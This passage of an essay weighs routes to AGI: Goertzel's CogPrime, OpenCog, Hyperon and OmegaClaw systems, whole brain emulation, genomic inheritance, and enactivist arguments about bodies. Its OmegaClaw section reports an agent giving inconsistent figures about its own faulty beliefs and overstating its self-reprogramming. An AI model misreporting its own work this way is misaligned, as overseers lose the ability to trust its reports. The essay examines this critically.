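CogPrime's memory for events departs openly from the brain's. People replay the past in their heads without accurate physics, which Goertzel thinks is only because the brain can't do the physics. An ordinary laptop can, so CogPrime stores many events as simulations that it can rerun or change, for example to find out whether a fallen tower would have stood on a wider base. The hard part is choosing which simulations to run and extracting something useful from them. By 2012 his team had tried this only in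 fairly simple situations with virtual pets.

He is not confident that CogPrime's general learning methods can handle raw data from cameras and motors in real time, so he gives that job to a hierarchical network such as DeSTIN. Its lower layers pick out small local patterns, and its higher layers combine them into objects and events. He wants close links between this network and the AtomSpace, so that what the robot is thinking about affects what it sees. Everything CogPrime would learn from a body has to pass through these links, and in 2012 his team had built only crude versions of them.

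CogPrime has no separate subsystem for goals. The programmers supply a few top-level goals, such as learning new things, protecting the robot's body and pleasing the teacher, a goal that has its own risks. PLN works out subgoals, and ECAN divides the budget among them.

### From a request to a car man

Goertzel uses one task to show how all these processes would work together. A teacher asks a finished CogPrime, in a robot or a virtual body, "Build me something with blocks that I haven't seen before." The steps below are in a convenient order, but many would overlap.

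1. The agent's language tools interpret the request. It searches its memory for occasions when it built things that people liked, and it may reload from disk the state its mind was in at the time.
2. ECAN gives the goal of pleasing the teacher a large budget, because there is a fairly clear way to achieve it. The goal of gaining knowledge gets less for now.
3. PLN connects this goal to the subgoal of building something the teacher will like, and the agent starts putting blocks together. Its records of its own past activity suggest trying ideas out internally first, so ECAN also funds the simulation engine.
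4. The first attempts fail. As the agent takes each one apart, the nodes for it lose most of their short-term importance. They may keep enough long-term importance for the agent to recall them later.
5. The same records show that newly formed concepts often surprise people. ECAN therefore funds concept blending, a process that merges existing concepts. It produces a lot of material that the agent discards or stores, along with "car-man".
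6. A car-man needs arms, so MOSES or hill-climbing searches for a procedure that makes an arm from blocks. PLN predicts whether the structure will fall over and what it will look like, and a simulation of the teacher helps to predict the reaction.
7. The agent finishes a model with four wheels, a chassis, a torso, arms and a head, and asks whether the teacher likes it. The teacher calls it beautiful and asks what it is. ECAN and PLN work out what "it" refers to, and the language generator chooses the shortest description that fits, which is "car man".
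8. ECAN rewards the nodes and processes that led to the praise, so the agent becomes more likely to use them again.

The story makes the design much easier to understand and shows that its parts have useful information to exchange, but it is weak evidence that the design would work. Goertzel presents it as a thought experiment about a finished system and expects the real details to differ. Wherever the task gets hard, he names a process and assumes that it succeeds.

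Concept blending is the clearest case. A child-level system with 3,000 concepts could form about 4.5 million pairs, nearly all of which would make bad toys, so it needs a way to pick out car-man. Goertzel leaves that choice to inference and the simulated teacher, but predicting what a particular person will find new and delightful is most of the original problem.

He also points out that writing a narrow program for this scene would be far easier than building CogPrime. An observer who watched a robot build a car man would therefore learn little without knowing whether anyone had prepared the robot for that request.

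### The preschool

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's. Goertzel follows this suggestion by proposing a physical or virtual preschool where a young CogPrime would play and learn. It would be as varied as a human preschool but not an exact copy, because a robot's body can do different things from a child's. Teachers would combine free play with imitation, reward, correction and spoken instruction.

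Language is an exception to the childlike approach. Children seem to be born with biases that help them learn to talk, but nobody knows exactly what these biases are. Goertzel therefore starts the system with ready-made software for analysing English and plans to let it revise the rules from experience. This shortcut is sensible, but a CogPrime that learned to talk this way would not have done so from a human-like childhood alone.

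The curriculum covers 14 areas of competence: perception, physical action, memory, learning, reasoning, planning, attention, motivation, emotion, understanding oneself and others, social interaction, communication, numbers, and building and inventing things. Goertzel compiled the list from developmental psychology and existing AI research and doesn't claim that it is complete. Child psychology no longer has one accepted theory of how the mind develops, so he had no single sequence of stages to follow. Each area contains several skills with a sample task for each. Three of the tasks give an idea of the range:

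- The robot slides blocks down a ramp held at different angles. The teacher then asks it to make a block slide fast, to see whether it has learned how to hold the ramp.
- Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Cassio is watching. Cassio leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. Cassio comes back, and Ben asks him to get the ball. The robot has to go where Cassio is about to go, which is the red box.
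- The robot has to build a tower by the end of the day and needs help. Ben is the person most likely to help, but he says yes more often when he is alone, and he dislikes nagging. The robot should wait until he is alone and then ask.

The two-box task is a version of a test that psychologists have given to young children since the 1980s. To pass, the robot has to keep track of what Cassio believes as well as what is true. If it goes to where the ball is, it will fail.

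According to Goertzel, a system that performs well on varied measures in seven of the 14 areas has made very substantial progress towards human-level AGI, and one that does so in 90% of them, or about 13, is "almost there". He would count success on a quarter of the measures as interesting progress.

Two teams could give the same robot very different scores on this scale. Goertzel recommends giving each skill several tasks of increasing difficulty and a numerical measure, but his paper supplies only the sample tasks, with no pass marks. Fourati's objection to averages also applies, because a robot that remembered nothing from one day to the next might fail in two or three areas and still score far above the halfway line.

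Goertzel would probably accept much of this. He doubts that anyone can devise a rigorous test of partial progress that would convince sceptics and be impossible to game. He wants the scale for his own team, who know how their system works and whether they have built in the answers. That is a reasonable use for it, but outsiders lack this knowledge and so cannot take a score on trust.

### What Goertzel and his colleagues built

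CogPrime developed from several earlier systems. According to *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel spent much of the early 1990s writing programs that organised themselves by recognising patterns. They led to no practical applications, and he wondered whether they were too small or wrong in principle. In the late 1990s he tried a larger system, Webmind, which was meant to run many such programs across the internet, but the technology of the time was inadequate. The more structured Novamente Cognition Engine came next. OpenCog, the open-source software that contains the working parts of CogPrime, is related to these systems.

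Some of those parts have been useful on their own. Goertzel reports that MOSES has analysed biological and financial data for commercial clients and PLN has combined statements from medical abstracts to suggest new hypotheses. These uses show that the algorithms work on real problems, but not whether the parts together would form a mind.

In the first embodied tests, in 2007 and 2008, the team used a variant of OpenCog to control dogs in a virtual world. The dogs learned new behaviours from imitation and reward, and they answered simple questions and commands in English. They also explored without prompting and used what they remembered in later learning. One system therefore showed several of the abilities the preschool requires, which counts in the design's favour. But Goertzel gives no success rates, numbers of trials or comparison with a simpler program. He also says that the dogs did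 not come close to the intelligence of real dogs or human children.

In 2009 and 2010 the team ran preliminary experiments with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A separate subsystem handled the robot's perception and movement, and Goertzel describes its connection to OpenCog as extremely simplistic. He gives no scores for these experiments either. The experiments bear most directly on his claim about experience through a body, but they tested little of what he thinks such a body needs.

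By 2012 the team was working on characters in a world like the video game Minecraft. They wanted a character to watch another build steps to reach a high object and then apply the idea elsewhere. If it had no material for steps, for instance, it might build a ladder or ask someone tall for help. Goertzel wanted general learning methods to produce this behaviour with very little feedback from teachers. He described these tasks as current work and admitted that AGI systems still struggled with creative block play, which children and even apes find easy.

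*OpenCog Hyperon* describes the next large step, a rewrite that keeps the old cognitive principles but replaces most of the software to make the system faster to scale up, easier to use and mathematically cleaner. Goertzel and his colleagues designed its new programming language, MeTTa, so that programs could inspect and modify themselves. The scale of the rewrite suggests that the old software had become an obstacle. That may explain some of the slow progress, but it doesn't show that the design would have worked on better software.

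Robotics and Automation News reported that Goertzel's organisation, SingularityNET, and its partners unveiled a first alpha version of the Hyperon framework at the Web Summit in Lisbon. In a statement from the ASI Alliance, a group of organisations he heads, Goertzel said that the AtomSpace and MeTTa were now extremely fast and scalable and that work remained. Speed matters a great deal for a design that might need more computing power than is available, but a fast memory does not show that the system learns well.

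In late 2025 Goertzel released a white paper that combines Hyperon with PRIMUS, a newer cognitive architecture. MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025), an article on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, describes a system in which loops direct goals and the search for patterns, other tools do particular jobs, and all of them share one memory. Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes* add that neural networks can either connect to this memory from outside or run inside it. If these second-hand summaries are right, neural networks now have a much larger role in the plan than they had in CogPrime in 2012, when they mainly handled perception and movement.

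### OmegaClaw

OmegaClaw, the newest system in the family, shows how far the work has moved in that direction. Ordinary language models conduct its conversations, and Hyperon adds a layer of symbolic memory and reasoning. The main control loop is about 200 lines of MeTTa, according to the guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*. *OmegaClaw Core* says that the loop runs continuously and the agent manages its own goals, unlike a chatbot that works one session at a time.

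Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* (2026) describes exchanges with an OmegaClaw agent called Max Botnick. A colleague had earlier asked the agent to check its beliefs about itself, and it recorded seven. When another colleague challenged them, five turned out to be inflated. Goertzel later gave the agent a mathematical paper he had written with help from several language models. The paper was about when honesty benefits an intelligent system that can modify itself. The agent objected that a system cannot correct a false belief it has no way of noticing, and cited the five inflated beliefs as evidence. It proposed comparing different parts of its memory on a schedule, whether or not anything seemed wrong. Goertzel agreed and revised the paper.

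The objection is good, and the agent used a record of its own past to make it. A system with no lasting memory could not have done that unless someone supplied the record. But the details are less impressive, because the agent's figures are inconsistent. It first reported that the colleague's challenge had exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven. Later it reported that the challenge had caught two out of seven, and it calculated a detection rate of 0.286. In the revised paper, that rate is the share of hidden errors that an audit exposes. If there were five errors and the challenge caught two, the rate should be 0.4, and if it caught all five, the rate should be 1.

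Goertzel writes in his subtitle that the agent reprogrammed itself. When he asked about this a few days later, the agent replied that it had built substantial pieces of the audit system but they were not yet running in its main loop.

This conversation doesn't show how much the Hyperon layer contributed, because language models had already learned to discuss mathematics and honesty from human writing. One fairly simple experiment that would help is to give the same tasks to the same language model with and without the symbolic layer, and count how many false beliefs about itself each version detects. Goertzel instead offers a qualitative impression that such agents have more "there" to them than an ordinary chatbot. He stresses that Max is not human-level AGI, and he lists sophisticated inference control and creative concept formation, the abilities that produce the car man in the blocks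 story, among the things it still lacks.

OmegaClaw also provides little evidence about the role of childhood or bodies. Goertzel claims that the agent connected abstract mathematics to the workings of its own code, which he distinguishes from connecting words to things it perceives in the world. He reported no preschool results for the agent, the virtual dogs or the Nao robots. The accounts of all these systems come mostly from their builders or the builders' partners, so an independent evaluation would be much stronger evidence.

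### The trouble with testing it

This record is thin partly because of the design. Goertzel admits that CogPrime is hard to test meaningfully until nearly all of it works together, and even the blocks task involves almost every process. He estimated that refining, building and testing such a system would take at least dozens of years of expert labour.

This is an honest admission, but because nobody can test the design until it is nearly finished, nobody can refute it before then. After any disappointing result, its defenders can point to a part that was still missing, and they may be right.

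In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (2026), Goertzel described the opposite danger. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to improve itself.) Each component needs a lot of adjustment before it works at a practical scale, and he argues that adjusting dozens of them at once inside one agent is intractable. With 30 components and only three possible settings for each, there would be about 200 trillion combinations. He proposes starting with a group of OmegaClaw agents, measuring them on a range of tests, and improving them step by step under supervision.

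This is a much better plan for finding out what works, because it starts from a system that already works. But an improvement would show that a Hyperon component helps a language model, whereas the 2012 argument was that the components would produce general intelligence together, given a body and a childhood. And if Goertzel and Monroe are right that ten processes may help one another when no five of them do, the step-by-step tests could lead researchers to discard a component just because the components it works with had not been added yet.

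Goertzel writes that a system capable of the preschool-level blocks task would be "not that far" from adult human level, because all the basic components would be in place. But he also concedes that it would lack a young brain's developmental mechanisms. A child's brain changes physically for many years while the child learns. It forms far more connections than it will keep and then removes many of them, and some of the areas involved in planning are among the last to mature. Parents and teachers don't have to arrange these changes, but CogPrime's engineers would have to build something that does the same job, or hope that experience alone is enough.

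Goertzel's own remark about apes makes "not that far" hard to accept. If apes find creative block play easy, they have many of the abilities the task requires, as well as bodies, childhoods and rich surroundings. People have raised apes at home and taught them for years, but no ape has developed adult human intelligence. The car man task also requires conversation, which apes can't manage, so a CogPrime that passed it would have an ability they lack. It could still be missing whatever lets a preschool child develop the intelligence of an adult.

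## The case for copying the brain

Nobody knows exactly what enables a preschool child to develop adult intelligence, but an accurate enough copy of the child's brain would include it. Researchers who favour copying disagree about how much to copy. Some want to reproduce a whole brain, neuron by neuron. Others think the wiring people are born with matters most, or that a few of the brain's learning algorithms would be enough.

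### Reproducing a brain without understanding it

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out a detailed plan for a complete copy of the brain, following a workshop in Oxford with experts in neuroscience, scanning and computing. They argue that engineers need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If both are accurate enough, the software will behave as the brain does, and nobody has to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. For example, if certain rhythms of activity help people to think, an accurate copy will produce those rhythms even if its builders have never noticed them.

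Copying the brain avoids Loosemore's objection to designed minds, because the brain's parts already work together. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that the builders would need to understand enough to know which data to collect and how to tell whether the copy works.

They also define emulation more strictly than everyday usage does. Suppose a system has an internal state x, which changes by a rule f as input I arrives and produces an output O:

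x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its state also changes by the rule f, apart from a relabelling of the states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if someone asks about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, the model will probably invent an answer, while an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

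Every copy of the brain has to stop at some level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 levels, from large modules of the mind down to quantum interactions between molecules. Their plan depends on what they call scale separation, which means that details below a certain level don't matter individually. Computers have this property. A program that emulates an old games console has to track the bits in the console's memory, but not the currents in its circuits. A turbulent fluid lacks this property, because small eddies change the large ones. If the brain is like the fluid, emulation may be infeasible.

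The workshop's rough consensus was that a copy would need a level of detail somewhere between level 4, a network of neurons that fire individually, and level 6, which adds chemical concentrations inside each part of a cell. This came from an informal poll of people who had come to discuss emulation, so it is weak evidence. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the necessary level of detail as unresolved.

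### From a brain to a program

The plan has three main steps:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. They then photograph every slice with electron microscopes, which can show individual synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another.
2. **Reconstruction.** Software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice, identifies its type and finds its synapses. It also has to estimate how strongly each synapse affects the next cell. People correct the mistakes.
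3. **Simulation.** A computer runs the resulting model, connected to a robot or a simulated body in a simulated environment.

Zanichelli and colleagues add recordings of living brains, because a wiring diagram does not show how active each neuron is or how strong its connections are.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, including 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum. Estimates of its synapses range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Images of the whole brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill at least two billion terabytes. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to identify synapses was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it. Experts then spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron they checked, and the first release included only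 104 corrected cells.

At that speed, correcting a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Software is rapidly reducing this labour. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on fish larvae. Even at $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish larva's.

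Running a copy of a brain looks easier than making one. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo written with help from a language model, estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips to run at the speed of a living brain, mostly to hold the synapses in memory. Even 40,000 chips would be a small fraction of the world's stock of AI chips, which the memo puts at tens of millions.

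### What the existing models reproduce

Nobody has yet made a faithful emulation of any animal, including the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the most advanced models of several animals, and each model leaves out a great deal:

| Subject | Model | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
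| Worm | BAAIWorm: 136 detailed neurons and a simulated body | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical | More than half the neurons, learning and most other behaviour |
| Fruit fly's brain | More than 127,000 simple neurons, wired according to a complete map | Activity in the circuits for feeding and for cleaning the antennae | A body, learning, electrical junctions and most chemical signalling |
| Fruit fly's body | A detailed physical model with an artificial neural network in control | Walking, flight and rapid turns | The fly's own brain |
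| Mouse's visual cortex | A network that learned from recordings of living neurons | The response of individual neurons to new videos | The actual wiring and the rest of the brain |
| Human brain | Digital Twin Brain: 86 billion simple neurons, fitted to brain scans | Patterns of blood flow during a visual task | The actual wiring between neurons, and nearly all human behaviour |

The model of the fly's brain is the best evidence so far that copying works. It uses a connectome, a complete wiring diagram, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The modellers tuned only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, and took the rest from the wiring and a standard description of how neurons fire. Of the model's 164 predictions, such as which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar, 91% agreed with experiments. If the wiring hardly mattered, such a simple model should have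 done much worse. Philip Shiu, who led this work, also co-wrote the 2025 report that describes it, so a test by another group would be useful.

But these predictions concern activity in a few well-studied circuits, and they do not show that the model could keep a fly alive. Artificial networks trained by imitation and reward control the simulated flies that walk and fly realistically. One team has connected a model of the fly's visual system, partly based on the connectome, to a simulated body that follows another fly. This begins to join the two lines of work, but it leaves out most of the brain.

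Work on the worm shows why a wiring diagram isn't enough. Researchers activated neurons one at a time and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the diagram didn't predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with, an effect that even a perfect copy of the synapses would miss.

For mice, the wiring diagram is far from complete. The largest detailed map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers also can't record every neuron in a living mouse's brain, because light scatters in the tissue before it reaches the deeper parts. They will have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. The mouse model in the table avoids this problem because it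 is trained on recordings to predict what the neurons do. It is a simulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, because it doesn't reproduce the circuit that produces the activity.

According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, most demonstrations also keep the strength of every synapse fixed, so the model can respond to events but cannot form lasting memories. In a real brain, long-term learning depends on gene activity, new proteins, hormones and sleep. The rules for how synapses change are hard to measure because imaging synapses in enough detail requires destroying the tissue, so researchers cannot look at the same synapse again a day later. An emulation without these rules could not grow up, and it would have much the same gap as GPT-5, which scored zero for storing new memories.

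Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion article to the 2025 report, suggests that the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. Both timelines depend on funding and on more people joining the field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

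### The inheritance in the genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador proposed copying much less. In his 2019 paper *A critique of pure learning*, he argued that animals owe most of their behaviour to wiring they are born with rather than to clever learning. Spiders hunt without being taught, and a foal can walk within hours of birth. On this view, evolution did most of the learning over hundreds of millions of years, so each animal starts with the results and can pick up the rest quickly.

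This inheritance has to pass through the genome, which is far too small to list the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries two bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. To say where a connection goes, one has to pick out one neuron among 86 billion, which takes

log₂(86,000,000,000) ≈ 36 bits.

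At the low estimate of 100 trillion synapses, the list would need 3.6 quadrillion bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without recording how strong each connection is.

A worm's genome has ample room to list the worm's chemical synapses. Naming one of its 300 neurons takes about eight bits, so a list of its roughly 5,000 chemical synapses would need some 40,000 bits, and the genome can hold about 200 million. Even so, Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to 40 or 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. The worms largely share a plan for which neurons touch, but not for which of those contacts become synapses.

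The human genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain, such as a rule that one type of cell connects to nearby cells of another type. Zador called this limit on the genome's size the genomic bottleneck and suggested that it might be an advantage. Rules too short to specify every detail have to capture patterns useful in many situations.

A machine without this inheritance needs a substitute for it. Its designers can build in some structure, as Goertzel does when he gives CogPrime ready-made language software and a slight bias towards hierarchies. They can also use a long training process to do some of what evolution did. Zador argues that the training of an artificial neural network has to do the job of both evolution and individual learning. This helps to explain why a language model needs far more text than a child ever hears. If he is right, a machine that starts almost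 blank will learn less from one human-like childhood than a child does.

The same arithmetic also supports the case against copying the brain. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, and much of that concerns other organs or has no known function. An engineer might find a different program of similar size that does the same job. Even a short program can be extremely hard to find, though, and the genome also relies on a living cell and a developing body to carry out its instructions. But an adult's connectome mixes the inborn structure with the effects of chance and a lifetime of experience, so copying all of it is a very laborious way to obtain the part that a newborn already has.

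The arithmetic gives only an upper limit on how much is inherited. To find out how much inborn structure contributes to a particular ability, researchers need experiments that control what a young animal experiences.

### Copying only the algorithms

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the research company Numenta, wants to copy the learning method of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that roughly the same circuit, a small column of cells, repeats throughout the neocortex. Hawkins builds on this idea in his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), arguing that each of about 150,000 columns learns its own models of objects by tracking where on an object its input comes from as the body moves. The columns then combine what they have each detected, a process he calls voting. When several fingers touch a cup, the column for each fingertip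 has too little information to identify it, but together the columns can do so quickly.

If Hawkins is right, engineers would need to understand one kind of column and repeat it many times, without scanning anyone's brain. Neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is, since its areas differ in cell types and layers. Even if all the columns work the same way, nobody has shown that enough of them would produce human-level reasoning.

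The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain along similar lines in his 2022 series on brain-like AGI. In his account, a large learning system, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no useful knowledge. A much smaller steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies inborn drives and reactions. Byrnes thinks engineers might reproduce the learning system's algorithms, and he studies how to make the resulting AI safe.

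Byrnes and Zador agree that evolution contributed something essential, but they disagree about where it is. Byrnes thinks most of it is in learning algorithms and drives, in which case a machine could start with an almost empty memory and still learn as a child does. Zador thinks it is in detailed wiring throughout the brain. If he is right, designers would have to supply much more.

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) propose borrowing more widely from the brain. They start from what brains do well and current AI does badly. A language model goes through long, expensive training and is then used with its weights fixed, while people keep learning over seconds, days and years. Attempts to make language models learn continuously tend to damage what they learned earlier. People add new memories every day, and sleep helps to store them with little harm to old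 ones. Brains also use very little power. Fellous and colleagues leave open whether AI should start with concepts of space, time and quantity, as a child may.

The brain has solved problems that engineers still have, which is a good reason to study it but a weaker reason to think they must use its solutions. For example, a memory that works more like a database might also let a machine learn every day without forgetting.

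Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and his colleagues at the University of Waterloo presented in 2012, falls between a cognitive architecture and an emulation. It has 2.5 million simulated neurons, grouped to correspond to areas of the human brain, including those for vision, working memory and choosing actions. Its simulated eye receives 28-by-28-pixel images of digits and symbols, and it writes its answers with a simulated arm. It can do eight tasks, such as copying a handwritten digit, counting, repeating a list and completing a pattern like those in IQ tests. When it repeats a list, it recalls the first and last items most accurately, as people do.

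Eliasmith's team decided what each group of neurons in Spaun should compute and then calculated connections that would make it do so, rather than taking the wiring from a brain scan. Spaun can switch between its eight tasks without any change to the program, and it can learn which of several options brings the most reward. But it can't learn entirely new tasks, which children do all the time.

The Digital Twin Brain has about 34,000 times as many neurons as Spaun but can do much less. The coarse scans it was built from show roughly which regions connect, but not which neurons do. Many neurons are evidently of little use without the right connections, whether these come from a designer, a scan or learning.

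Emulation does have one practical advantage over CogPrime, which is hard to test until it is nearly complete. Emulation researchers can try their methods on a worm and then a fly before they attempt a mouse. This staged testing is the closest either field has to the wind tunnel in which the Wright brothers tested small model wings.

### Whether a copy would be safer

Some people hope that a machine with a brain like ours would also be easier to align with human values, a motive for emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues mention. The argument is that an accurate copy of a kind and sensible person would have that person's motives, so nobody would have to define kindness in code. People also have long experience judging one another's characters and almost none judging a new kind of mind.

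Bostrom took this advantage seriously in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but warned that pursuing it might backfire. Researchers would learn a good deal about how the brain works long before anyone completed an emulation, and someone could use this partial knowledge to build a brain-inspired AI. It might learn as powerfully as a brain without having human motives, and its builders might understand it less well than a system they had designed from clear principles. Bostrom thought this could be the least safe of the three routes. He added that even after a successful emulation, people or emulations would probably go on to build other kinds of AI, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions.

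Hawkins is much less worried about partial copies. He thinks a machine with something like a neocortex, but without the older parts of the brain, would have no desire for power or survival unless someone gave it one. Leaving out the older parts removes human greed and fear, but probably also the drives behind human kindness, which is Byrnes's concern. The machine would still need goals to do anything useful, and its designers would have to choose them.

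*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* explains how a complete copy could also go wrong. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, but small chemical changes can noticeably alter how they feel and learn. Antidepressants change emotional responses, and lack of sleep disrupts memory. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore begin as a good likeness of the original person and gradually become someone else.

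This failure would be hard to catch, because the copy could pass every test on its first day. The comparison with drugs is only an analogy, and nobody has an emulation to test it on. But it does mean that "inherits human motives" is a claim about the motives the copy will have later as well as those it starts with. Even a perfect copy would live in circumstances that no human has experienced. Its owners could run thousands of copies at once, possibly much faster than a living brain, and a decent person's behaviour in ordinary life is weak evidence about what those copies would do with that much power.

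The same memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent progress in AI. This estimate is a weak answer to Bostrom's warning, because it concerns when AGI arrives rather than what kind arrives, and it comes from an appendix that, by the author's account, a language model mostly wrote. A better answer is that engineers have made very capable systems with little help from brain scans, so research on emulation is no longer the most likely source of a dangerous machine. That progress also means a safe emulation would probably come too late to be the first AGI.

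On balance, an accurate copy of a well-chosen person would be easier to trust than an unfamiliar machine of equal ability. A partial copy has this advantage only if its builders also reproduce that person's motives, which would require knowing how those motives work.

### Landgrebe and Smith's objection

Landgrebe and Smith think that emulating the brain is the only way to engineer human-level intelligence, but they deny that anyone can model the brain mathematically. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument that AGI is impossible because an emulation would need a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do, and no such model can be made.

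Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, points out that much of Landgrebe and Smith's evidence concerns existing mathematics. They repeatedly write that no known or available model fits the brain, but it doesn't follow that nobody will ever find one. Rapaport also notes that a textbook on complex systems that they cite rejects the view that such systems are incomprehensible and describes them as algorithmic.

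He then questions their demand for exact predictions. People talk, work and drive without being able to predict one another exactly. A self-driving car would be worth having if it caused fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if nobody could prove it perfectly safe.

Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated part of this dispute. They accept that even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors grow until a copy and its original do different things. But brains are noisy, and people go on thinking sensibly despite the noise. A copy only has to stay within the range of things the original might have done. Similarly, a weather model that can't predict whether it will rain in Oxford a month from now can still produce a realistic month of Oxford weather.

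To rule out emulation, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that the brain has no scale separation, so that no level of detail short of the whole physical system is enough. That might be true. The difficulties with the worm give some reason to worry that it is, since chemical signals that looked like minor details turned out to matter. But needing more detail than expected is far from proof that nobody could ever make a model.

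Their other premise, that only an emulation would do, has less support. Rapaport describes AI as an attempt to find out how much of cognition a computer can carry out, and emulating a brain is one way to try. He adds that there is no generic human brain to emulate. Human intelligence varies, and a machine only has to fall within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith themselves define AI as modelling the functions of the brain, which allows something other than a brain to perform them.

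The case for emulation is that copying the brain would be sufficient. If scale separation holds and engineers collect the right data and learning rules, the emulation should think as a person does. This does not show that copying is necessary, and a working emulation would show that living tissue is not. Zador's argument comes closer to showing that copying is necessary, because a learner does need a good starting structure. That structure does not have to be the brain's, although the brain's is the only one known to be good enough.

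An emulation could eventually help test Goertzel's claim. A copy of an adult's brain would reveal little about the value of a childhood, because the adult would already have had one. But researchers could emulate a newborn's brain, give it a body and an upbringing, and then repeat the upbringing with simplified versions of the brain to find out which biological details are unnecessary. The experiment would be ethically dreadful if the copies could suffer. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a much more modest version, in which researchers measure everything they can in worms, flies and fish larvae to find out which details a faithful model needs. The results will be useful, but none of these animals can show what it takes to grow into a human adult.

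## Does general intelligence need a body at all?

CogPrime would learn through a body, and so would an emulated newborn. Physical tasks such as making coffee require a body, but it is much less clear whether a machine needs one to learn to reason, plan and talk. Some philosophers think it needs a living body. Many researchers in robotics and psychology think a body matters because of what a machine can learn through it. Others think a machine could manage without one, and language models have made that view much harder to dismiss.

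### A body that can die

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, enactivists think that understanding minds requires looking at how living beings interact with their environments. The approach dates from *The Embodied Mind*, a 1991 book by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. Froese and Ziemke apply it to robots in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009).

A thermostat senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it senses next. A robot with sensors and motors has a more complicated version of the same loop. Froese and Ziemke think that a machine needs such a loop before anything can matter to it, but that the loop is not enough, because the thermostat's goal belongs to whoever set the dial. Adding motives to the program doesn't help. A programmer can give a robot one input for hunger and another for thirst, and both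 will affect what it does, but the robot wants a drink only in a figurative sense.

For the missing ingredient they turn to the philosopher Hans Jonas. A machine exists whether it is running or switched off. An animal has to keep breathing, eating and repairing itself, and if it stops for long it no longer exists. Food and poison therefore matter to an animal in a way that nothing matters to a thermostat. Froese and Ziemke turn this idea into two requirements:

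- Constitutive autonomy means that a system continually produces the processes that make it up, under conditions in which it would otherwise fall apart. In a living cell, for example, the metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane stops the metabolism's chemicals from drifting away.
- Adaptivity means that a system monitors whether it is approaching the limits of what it can survive, and acts to stay within them.

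With autonomy alone, an event is either fatal or not. Adaptivity allows for degrees, since a bacterium running short of sugar can swim towards more before it starves. Froese and Ziemke expect to add further requirements, so they don't claim that autonomy and adaptivity would be enough.

CogPrime would fail the first requirement. One of its top-level goals is to protect the robot's body, but programmers set that goal, and someone could switch the robot off for a year and still have the same robot. Froese and Ziemke require only that a system generate its own identity "at some level of description", not that it be made of living tissue, so some very unusual software might qualify. But they consider it impractical, and perhaps impossible, to build an artificial agent with a full metabolism.

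The argument is more persuasive about caring than about ability. Froese and Ziemke admit that their claim about metabolism does not follow necessarily, and they ask readers to judge it by how well it fits the rest of their theory. They also say that the limitation might not matter to an engineer. For example, an accurate emulation of a person's brain would probably fail their test too, because its owners could pause it and restart it unharmed. If it could still do that person's job, a system would not have to pass the test to have human-level ability. An enactivist could reply that no such emulation is possible, but that claim about brains needs its own evidence.

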